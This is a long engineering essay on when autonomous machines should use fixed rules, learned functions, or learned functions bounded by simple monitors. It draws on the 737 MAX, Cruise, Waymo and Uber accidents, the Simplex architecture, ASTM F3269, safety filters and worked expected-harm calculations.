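Bellamy (2019) notes that the Indonesian report identifies no single cause and lists 89 findings, including failures in maintenance, pilot reporting and certification. Still, the design faults were simple to correct. According to Flightradar24, Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, does nothing if their readings disagree, and pushes the nose down once instead of repeatedly. These are ordinary fixed measures, so the accidents are evidence against a badly specified response, not in favour of a learned one. A neural network given the same false angle might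 well have pushed the nose down too.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, commissioned a law firm to investigate an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) uses that investigation to reconstruct the events.

An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She walked past the front of the Cruise car, which accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

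| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| **0.78 seconds before** | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane |
| **0.41 seconds before** | The software detects an unidentified object and treats it as a pedestrian |
| **Impact** | The car hits her at 30 km/h, having slowed by less than 1 km/h |
| **1.78 seconds after** | The car stops with her underneath |
| **About 1.83 seconds after** | The car starts to pull over |

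The car had run over a woman in front of it, but the software classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact, so it dragged her for six metres, reaching 12 km/h. It could have continued for up to 30 metres, and stopped only because the software treated the slipping wheels as a mechanical fault. She survived with severe injuries.

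The car had sent a request for help to a remote assistance centre, but it didn't wait for an answer. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene.

Koopman's account has some gaps. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the published version is partly redacted. It gives no reason for the pull-over rule beyond reaching a low-risk state. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been responding to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic.

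### Separating the faults

In both accidents, a machine had incorrect information about its situation and carried out a programmed response to that information. An engineer can check the perception and the response for faults separately.

| | 737 MAX | Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| **What the software registered** | Nose too high | Side impact |
| **What was true** | Nose not too high | A person under the car |
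| **Written response** | Push the nose down, and repeat | Pull over |
| **Repair to perception** | Compare two sensors | Keep track of people after a collision |
| **Repair to the response** | Push once, with a limit | Stay still until a person has checked |

The Cruise car's software had no way to represent a collision between two other road users, so it lost track of the pedestrian when the Nissan hit her. A side camera captured her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. Koopman suggests that the training data had no examples of legs protruding from under a car. With perfect perception, the car would not have registered a side impact, and the rule would not have made it pull over.

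But the rule was also bad, because it let the car drive off based on one classification made within two seconds of a violent collision, when a mistake could kill someone. A rule to stay still after any collision that might involve a person would have prevented the dragging even if perception were no better. It would also guard against mistakes that nobody had anticipated.

A car that stays still blocks the road, but a rule that applies only after collisions would rarely cause this. Waymo's robotaxis have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Even if minor bumps made such stops ten times as common, each car would make one only about every 150,000 miles. Most of the complaints in San Francisco were about cars that had stopped without injuring anyone.

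Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, where California law requires drivers to slow down. A written rule to slow down would have given the car more time to brake. The lack of this rule therefore contributed to the serious harm that another fixed response did in this accident.

### A task with no fixed alternative

Better rules could have prevented the 737 MAX crashes and stopped the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian, but no set of rules could have driven that car across San Francisco. City driving doesn't meet most of the conditions for a fixed response. For example, a car can't directly measure whether a shape at the kerb is a child or a litter bin.

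Changing the surroundings can make fixed behaviour possible, but only by building a separate track, as on the Docklands Light Railway. A machine that drives people from door to door on existing streets needs at least learned perception. A fixed alternative would perform so poorly there that the learned function can be safer, even though its safety is hard to assure. It still has to be compared with a human driver.

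### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which compares its own cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
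| **Any reported injury** | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| **Pedestrian injured** | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Most of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals in the table come from the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events. This calculation assumes the human rate is known exactly, but that rate is also an estimate, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

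Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates from police crash records and traffic data for the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also assumed that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The result for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as "unknown" if the report is unavailable. If five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86 per cent.

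Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough. Human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over the same distance, so even a record of none would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

Waymo has an interest in the result because it was studying its own product, but others can check it. Operators have to report these crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result from insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

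*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes, but it does not measure crash rates.

### A comparison with people

Waymo's study compares the company's cars with human drivers, not with a simpler machine. Fixed devices that need no learned judgement could remove some of the risk that human drivers create. Examples are a speed limiter and a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

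Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents roughly one crash in eight overall. Waymo reports preventing about four in five crashes with injuries. The comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that a better set of fixed safety features probably wouldn't close it. Still, a fair test would combine braking with speed limiters and alcohol locks, and Waymo's data can't show how that combination would perform.

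Waymo's cars also combine learned and specified parts. They are programmed to keep to the speed limit, use detailed maps, stay within approved areas, and can ask a remote worker for information. The crash rates show that a machine with learned functions can do a task that fixed behaviour alone can't, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. Because the rates measure the whole system, they don't show how much of the benefit came from learning.

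### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's low crash rate has not prevented repeated failures in particular situations. The company issued five recalls in twelve months:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2025** | 3,067 | Moved off before a school bus had turned off its stop signals | New software |
| **May 2026** | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | Restrictions on where and when the cars drive |
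| **July 2026** | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and operating procedures |
| **November 2026** | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now |
| **November 2026** | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

The school-bus fix may not have worked. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, had written to Waymo about 19 documented cases in Austin. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

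A remote worker's mistake caused at least one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, records that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus. A fixed rule to stay stopped while the stop arm was out would have been safer than relying on the worker's answer, provided the car could recognise the arm.

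In the flood case, the software detected the water correctly but responded to it wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the road might be impassable and continued at a lower speed. A written rule to stop for deep water would have addressed this failure.

The construction zones were harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in late June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Banned From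 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere.

The crash comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it doesn't measure these freeway problems. NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car injured a child near a primary school.

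### Whether a good average is enough

Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall rate of harm does not make a vehicle acceptably safe. They imagine an automated system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died each year with human drivers, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die with the new system, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the system, would bear more of the risk.

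Koopman and Widen give other examples. A car might automatically break the law by rolling slowly through stop signs because this reduces rear-end collisions. A system might save lives overall while killing more of the emergency workers who attend crashes. They therefore want designers to treat safety as a set of constraints, including limits on total risk and on particular behaviours and patterns of harm.

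The obvious reply is that each death prevented counts, whoever would have died. Rejecting the system in the example would save 20 pedestrians a year, but 70 other people would die. It would be hard to tell their families that the pattern of deaths mattered more than the number. The same reasoning supports releasing cars before they are perfect, because people also die during the delay.

The reply is convincing when the only choice is to accept or reject the system. Usually, however, a company can correct the behaviour that harms pedestrians and keep most of the benefit. A constraint then forces the company to make that correction, which it could otherwise postpone because the system does well on average. The case for a constraint is weaker if meeting it would lead to many deaths, and anyone who proposes one should estimate how many.

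Waymo's figures differ from the example because injuries to pedestrians fell by more than injuries overall. The argument applies better to the school buses and construction zones, where a few dangerous incidents would hardly change a rate based on 271 million miles. Waymo partly accepts this point, stating that its crash comparison doesn't establish that its cars are "safe enough" and that it decides whether they are through a separate safety case before each release.

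The freeway ban protects construction workers, but some passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways than people are, the ban could increase injuries overall. Nobody has published enough freeway data to tell. The danger to workers is clear and the benefit of allowing the cars is unmeasured, so a temporary ban seems reasonable, as long as the regulator reviews it when better data arrive.

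### Signs that a fixed response is overstretched

A fixed response that suited its task when designers wrote it may become unsuitable as the machine moves into new places. Three signs of this appear in maintenance and operating records before an accident happens.

A growing list of exceptions is one sign that a fixed response may be the more dangerous choice. Each exception can interact with the others, so the checking work grows faster than the list. Five exceptions form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190. A team should look at what the new exceptions have in common. If they are all attempts to describe in words something that people recognise at a glance, such as whether a worker is directing traffic or just standing in the road, learned perception may do better.

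Learned systems accumulate exceptions too. As an interim response to floods, Waymo excluded more weather conditions and marked more places on its maps. This is sensible, but if the exclusions keep growing, the system can do less than its designers intended.

Frequent overrides are another sign. If operators cancel 40 of every 100 activations, the team should review what would have happened had they not intervened. The rule doesn't fit the conditions if the operators were right 38 times, but if they were right only five times, they may need training or a display that explains why the machine acted. On the Lion Air flight, the captain overrode MCAS more than 20 times in a few minutes. A designer can program the machine to stop repeating an action and alert the crew when somebody keeps reversing it.

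The most serious sign is that operators switch the response off, because it can't protect anyone when it is off. Suppose an automatic brake would prevent half of the collisions on a site if every driver left it on, but 40 per cent of drivers disable it because it often stops for no reason. If collisions are spread evenly across drivers, the brake prevents only 30 per cent of them. A less sensitive version that would prevent 40 per cent with every driver using it, but that only 5 per cent disable, would prevent 38 per cent. The team should record how often drivers switch the response off and ask them why, without punishing them for the answer. If no setting prevents enough collisions with few enough false stops for drivers to leave it on, the team has a good reason to test a learned function.

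## Keeping a learned function within fixed limits

A team can let a learned function do a machine's everyday work while a simpler, specified function enforces the safety limit. Engineers then mainly have to show that the limit works, which is often easier than showing that the learned function never makes a dangerous mistake.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system gains the features of one and keeps the safety of the other.

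In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and they set a time limit. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

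A driving or flying command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out:

1. A complex controller, which may be a trained network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out the command.
3. If a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch lets the command through.
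4. If not, the switch rejects the command and the trusted controller takes over.

The trusted controller can do the machine's job poorly as long as it keeps the machine safe. On a delivery robot, it might only brake.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. Under the normal software, the 777 should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller is learned, but the same arrangement works whatever the complex controller is. It could even be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The infusion pump has to stay safe however often the patient presses the button.

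The complex controller must also be unable to interfere with the trusted one. If both run on the same computer, for example, a network that uses all the processing time could delay the braking command.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything, but it is already unsafe because it can't brake in time. The monitor has to act while the car's stopping distance is still shorter than the gap to the wall.

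A real monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s and needs 1.0 metre to stop, including its reaction time. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves 10 centimetres between checks. With a threshold of 1.0 metre, the robot would continue after a reading of 1.05 metres and have only 95 centimetres left at the next check. It would hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s. The threshold therefore has to be at least 1.1 metres, so that the robot still has a full metre at the first check that triggers the switch.

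This assumes the robot's speed stays the same between checks. If the learned function can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot could be moving at 1.1 m/s by the next check. By then it would have covered 10.5 centimetres and would need nearly 1.16 metres to stop, so the threshold rises to about 1.26 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the threshold rises to about 1.31 metres.

Engineers can work out the safe states in advance and store their boundary, which leaves the machine little to compute during operation. This may be impractical for a complicated machine, so the monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre at every check. The simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

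The F-16's ground collision avoidance system predicts its recovery in flight, and the pilot acts as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was calling "two recover" over the radio for the third time when the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

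Recovery must end in a state the machine can safely maintain. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its trusted controller might fly it in a circle. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If they return it as soon as the robot is safe, the robot may switch rapidly between controllers at the boundary, which can wear out its motors. To prevent this, they can keep the trusted controller in charge until the robot meets a separate release condition, such as having two metres of clear space.

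### How a limit reduces the testing

Suppose a team wants a robot to cause a serious collision no more than once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, the team would need to test the whole robot for about 30 million hours without a failure. It could instead aim for a learned function that makes a dangerous request no more than once in 1,000 hours, and a limit that misses no more than one such request in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, multiplying the rates gives one collision in 10 million hours. To support these rates, the team would need about 3,000 hours of testing for the learned function and 30,000 trials for the limit, all without a failure.

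This can save even more work after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the primary controller, provided the mechanism is safe for any command it receives. That helps with one of the worst problems of learned functions, that old test evidence may not apply to a retrained network. But if the evidence for the limit comes only from trials, retraining could produce dangerous commands of a kind the trials didn't include.

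Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller itself because, by this calculation, a learned function that made a dangerous request every hour would lead to a collision about every 10,000 hours, even with the same limit.

### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

Run-time assurance is the general name for systems that check and correct a controller during operation. The main standard for aircraft is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (current edition 2021). The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage.

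*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the design as it stood when the committee was drafting that edition. A safety monitor checks the aircraft, the complex function or both, and a switch selects one of several recovery functions when something goes wrong. An input manager checks incoming data before the other safety components use it. All these components need the assurance level normally required for the complex function's job. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and recovery functions must meet the highest level.

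The standard's most useful idea for a designer is coverage. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a delivery drone's only recovery function is to land immediately. Landing is safe over a field but not over a motorway, so the developers must either add another option, such as flying to the nearest field, or keep the drone away from motorways.

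*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents another Simplex variant, which checks the backup controller's plans during operation instead of requiring the controller to be verified in advance. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. The run-time check becomes more important because it is now the only part engineers can fully trust.

### Safety filters

A switch replaces the learned function's command completely, while a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to make it safe.

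Engineers first define a function h(x) that is zero or more when the machine's state x is safe and negative when it isn't. At the boundary, where h is zero, the machine stays safe only if h isn't falling. A control barrier function extends this condition to the whole safe region by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The machine can therefore approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but it must slow down as it gets closer. At each step, the filter searches for the command u that minimises the difference from the learned function's command:

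minimise (u − u_learned)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Suppose h is the distance in metres between a robot and a line half a metre from a wall, and α(h) is h. Since h falls at the robot's speed, the rule allows a speed of up to 1 m/s with one metre left, 0.5 m/s with half a metre left and zero at the line. If the learned function keeps outputting a command of 1 m/s, the filter doesn't change it until the robot is one metre from the line, and then slows the robot smoothly.

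The robot must be able to brake as hard as the filter requires, which in this example is up to 1 m/s². If the engineers chose α(h) = 2h to let the robot go faster near the wall, it would need to brake at up to 2 m/s², and a robot that could only brake at less than 1 m/s² would cross the line. A reaction delay requires a further margin.

The filter keeps the machine safe whatever command the learned function outputs, provided that the machine starts in a safe state, some command always satisfies the inequality, and the model of the machine is accurate. Finding a suitable h is difficult for complicated machines. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safe regions engineers can calculate are often much smaller than the real ones, so the filter may block many harmless commands.

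### Turning a network into readable rules

Engineers can also use learning during development and leave the network out of the finished product. They train a network in simulation, record what it does in many situations, and fit a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a series of questions with an action at the end of each branch. For example, a robot using one might brake if the gap ahead is under 1.3 metres, and otherwise choose its speed based on whether the gap is closing.

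The first tree will make mistakes that take the robot into situations the network rarely encountered. The engineers therefore run the tree in simulation, check what the network would do in those situations, add those actions to the record and fit a new tree. They repeat this until the tree performs well enough.

Researchers on the insulin project in Virginia did the reverse, turning a specified controller into a network to save computing power. A tree with six levels of questions has at most 64 endings, which an engineer could read and test. A tree with 20 levels could have more than a million and would be little easier to check than the network.

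The conversion doesn't make the rules safe, because a tree can copy the network's mistakes and add its own. But engineers can find and correct these mistakes before the machine goes into service. The method works best with a few inputs that have clear meanings, such as distance and speed. Even a short tree would be unreadable if it tested the brightness of individual pixels.

| Design | What runs in service | What engineers can guarantee | Main condition |
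|---|---|---|---|
| **Simplex switch** | Learned and trusted controllers | Recovery from every state the switch allows | The switch acts early enough |
| **ASTM F3269 system** | Complex function, monitor and recovery functions | Recovery wherever the system has coverage | The monitor detects every relevant failure |
| **Safety filter** | Learned function with corrected commands | The machine stays within the safe region | A safe command is always available |
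| **Readable policy** | A decision tree or similar rules | Whatever engineers can prove about the rules | The rules are short and their inputs reliable |

All four depend on accurate measurements and on a good enough model of the machine.

### Stepping down when conditions get worse

A machine often has safer choices than carrying on as normal or stopping. In the third stage of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues describe two ways to limit autonomous operation when a component fails or conditions deteriorate. The machine can use all its autonomous functions in a reduced operating domain, stay in its normal domain with reduced autonomous capability, or reduce both.

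Their example of a reduced domain is a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at a low maximum speed, so that it can take its passengers somewhere safe using only its short-range sensors. If the long-range sensors have a range of 100 metres and the short-range ones 20 metres, then with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the stopping-distance formula gives a top speed of about 68 km/h with the long-range sensors and 29 km/h without them.

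The second example is an insulin pump that loses its connection to the hospital's patient records. The pump must keep the infusion rate unchanged until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. Hawkins and colleagues call this a reduced domain too, but it looks more like a reduced capability, because the pump stays with the same patient and loses some of its actions. Whether the restriction is safe matters more than what it is called. Holding the rate steady could harm a patient whose blood sugar is already falling, so the pump should probably keep a fixed rule that stops the insulin at a low reading.

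A car entering emergency roadworks could reduce its domain by continuing to drive itself, but at a lower speed. Or it could reduce its capability by continuing at normal speed but only keeping to its lane, leaving everything else to the driver. The lower speed seems better if the driver hasn't been paying attention, since a handover at normal speed would leave them little time to understand the situation.

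Teams often define these restrictions late in development, when they discover how components fail. They should leave time to test the switch between modes, because a shuttle that takes ten seconds to detect a failed sensor will travel too fast for those ten seconds.

### When the monitor can't see the danger

A distance limit works only if the distance is measured accurately. A simple range sensor may be reliable enough for a robot near a wall, but a monitor for a car among pedestrians may need to identify which objects are people and predict where they are going, which usually takes learned perception. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar circularity in a design that replaces uncertain measurements with safe values. The safe values depend on the situation, so the system must first recognise its situation, which was the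 original problem.

Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Fenn and colleagues also doubt that a monitor could meet current aviation practice, which would require it to detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions. They accept that run-time assurance has worked well in aviation, but they question extending it to functions whose failures nobody can list.

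The learned function and the monitor may also miss the same hazards. In the earlier calculation, the limit missed only one dangerous request in 10,000. Suppose one dangerous request in ten happens because the camera system has missed a person, and the monitor relies on the same camera system. The monitor will miss the person too, so the robot could have a serious collision every 10,000 hours instead of every 10 million.

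Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces this risk. Fenn and colleagues cite an opposing argument that the monitor should share the main system's sensors because they will be better. Which is better depends on what the monitor has to measure. A cheap separate range sensor can be enough to detect that something is in the way, even if only the main system can tell what it is. The separate sensor still needs to be tested on objects it can miss, such as a translucent door.

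Another technique enlarges the boxes that a detector draws around objects, so that each box is sure to contain the whole object. The amount comes from a mathematical proof based on the detector's errors in development. This protects against badly placed boxes, but it can't help when the detector misses an object entirely.

A trusted controller can also cause an accident, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX when it acted on a false reading. Engineers should therefore limit what it can do, as Boeing later did, and test it with false readings as well as real emergencies.

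### The Uber accident in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

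The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

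Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

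After the accident, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle across the road. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the situation on a test track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the factory systems might have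 prevented the collision or made it less severe.

Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber solved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The NTSB criticised Uber for switching off the factory systems without replacing all their functions, which left an inattentive operator as the main protection in an emergency.

### Limits that intervene too often

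Uber added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since a test car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash. But the delay also applied to real emergencies. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have hit the woman at roughly 30 km/h instead of 63.

Uber gradually removed the delay after the accident and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. It was also improving its software in other ways, which suggests that better detection can reduce false alarms without making the car wait. The delay may still have been necessary before those improvements.

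A cautious limit on a robot can create the same pressure. A threshold of 1.31 metres may be enough near a wall, but a corridor needs a larger one because people walk towards the robot. If people often pass within that larger distance, the trusted controller will keep stopping the robot, and somebody will want to reduce the threshold or turn the limit off. The team should measure how often the trusted controller is in charge. If it is in charge half the time, the robot is mostly operating as a slow fixed system despite the expense of its learned function, and a well-designed fixed robot might do the job better.

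Engineers can often reduce the interventions without weakening the protection. Checking every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1 cuts the distance the robot travels between checks from 10 centimetres to 1. Better brakes and a lower normal speed also help.

Developers can also train the learned function to stay away from the limit. Some keep the safety mechanism running during reinforcement learning, where it is called a shield. This prevents dangerous experiments, but if the network loses no reward when the shield corrects it, it may learn to drive at a wall and rely on the shield to brake. Developers can discourage this by subtracting reward for every correction. They should also prevent the learned function from starting when the limit is off, since a network that has always trained with a shield may never have learned to stop by itself.

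## Weighing the options and recording the decision

Once a team has designed a fixed response, a learned function and a combination of the two, a rough calculation of expected harm can help it choose one, as long as the team checks how much the answer depends on uncertain figures. The example here uses the York delivery robots' blind corners, and all its figures are invented.

### Four designs for a blind corner

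Suppose a robot meets a hidden person at a blind corner 100 times a year. In 95 of these encounters, the corner is permanent and appears on the building's plan. In the other five, an object such as a bag has created a temporary corner. In each encounter, the chance of injuring the person is one in 10,000 if the robot has slowed down and one in 100 if it hasn't.

To find the expected harm, the team multiplies the number of encounters of each kind by the chance of injury and adds the results. For a fixed rule that slows the robot at mapped corners, this gives:

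(95 × 0.0001) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.0595 injuries a year

The rule covers 95 per cent of the encounters, but the remaining five cause 84 per cent of the expected injuries. A learned detector that looks for both kinds of corner and misses 2 per cent of them would give:

(98 × 0.0001) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.0298 injuries a year

The team could also keep the rule for mapped corners and add the detector for temporary ones, or make the robot drive slowly everywhere.

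| Design | Injuries a year if the detector misses 2% | Injuries a year if it misses 6.2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule at mapped corners** | 0.0595 | 0.0595 |
| **Learned detector alone** | 0.0298 | 0.0714 |
| **Rule plus detector** | 0.0110 | 0.0131 |
| **Slow driving everywhere** | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the detector alone halves the expected injuries compared with the rule, but with a miss rate of 6.2 per cent it is worse than the rule.

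### What two misses in 100 trials can support

The 2 per cent estimate might come from a test in which the detector missed two corners out of 100. A detector that really misses 4 or 5 per cent could easily produce the same result by luck. The rule of three applies only to tests without a failure, so here the team has to find the miss rate p at which two or fewer misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

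(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses. The solution, about 6.2 per cent, is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound.

The rule misses the 5 per cent of encounters that happen at temporary corners, so the detector is better only if it misses fewer than 5 per cent. The test doesn't establish that. If the team ran 200 trials and saw four misses, the estimate would still be 2 per cent, but the upper bound would fall to about 4.5 per cent and the detector would probably be better.

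The rule's figure is uncertain too. If the team counted 100 encounters and found five at temporary corners, the upper bound on that share is about 10 per cent, and the rule could lead to 0.11 injuries a year. It would be unfair to use a pessimistic figure only for the detector.

The combination's injury rate depends much less on either number. Even with both at their upper bounds, it is about 0.016 injuries a year, because the detector's mistakes matter only at the few corners the rule doesn't cover. If the detector missed every temporary corner, the robot would be no less safe at blind corners than with the rule alone. This holds only if the detector can slow the robot but can't cancel a slowdown. If it could cancel the slowdown at a mapped corner, its mistakes would affect all 100 encounters.

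If the 100 trials had the same mix of corners as the building, only about five were at temporary corners, and both misses might have been among them. The detector would then miss 40 per cent of the corners it was added to find, and the combination would give 0.0298 injuries a year instead of 0.0110. The team should therefore run all 100 trials at temporary corners, using the bags, boxes and chairs that people leave in the corridors.

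The chances of injury are probably the least certain inputs, since nobody can run collision tests on people. If both are twice as high as the team thinks, every total doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the number of injuries that a safer design prevents also doubles, which can change how much the team should spend on it.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only injuries to people hidden at corners. Osborne and colleagues identified another danger, which is that the robot may stop suddenly for a corner that isn't there. Suppose the detector causes 1,000 sudden stops a year and each has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring somebody walking behind. That adds 0.01 injuries a year and nearly doubles the combination's total, to 0.021. Making the robot slow down gradually would reduce this risk, but the detector would then have to recognise corners from further away.

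Failures that the rule and the detector share can matter just as much. Both may need to know where the robot is. If the positioning system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and neither protection works then, about once a year the robot passes a mapped corner at full speed with a person hidden behind it, which adds 0.0094 injuries a year. A detector that uses only the camera image would still recognise most of those corners. Hawkins and colleagues warn that duplicate components fail on the same inputs, and suggest having different teams build them or giving each a different specification. A low speed limit set in the motor controller would not depend on knowing the robot's position.

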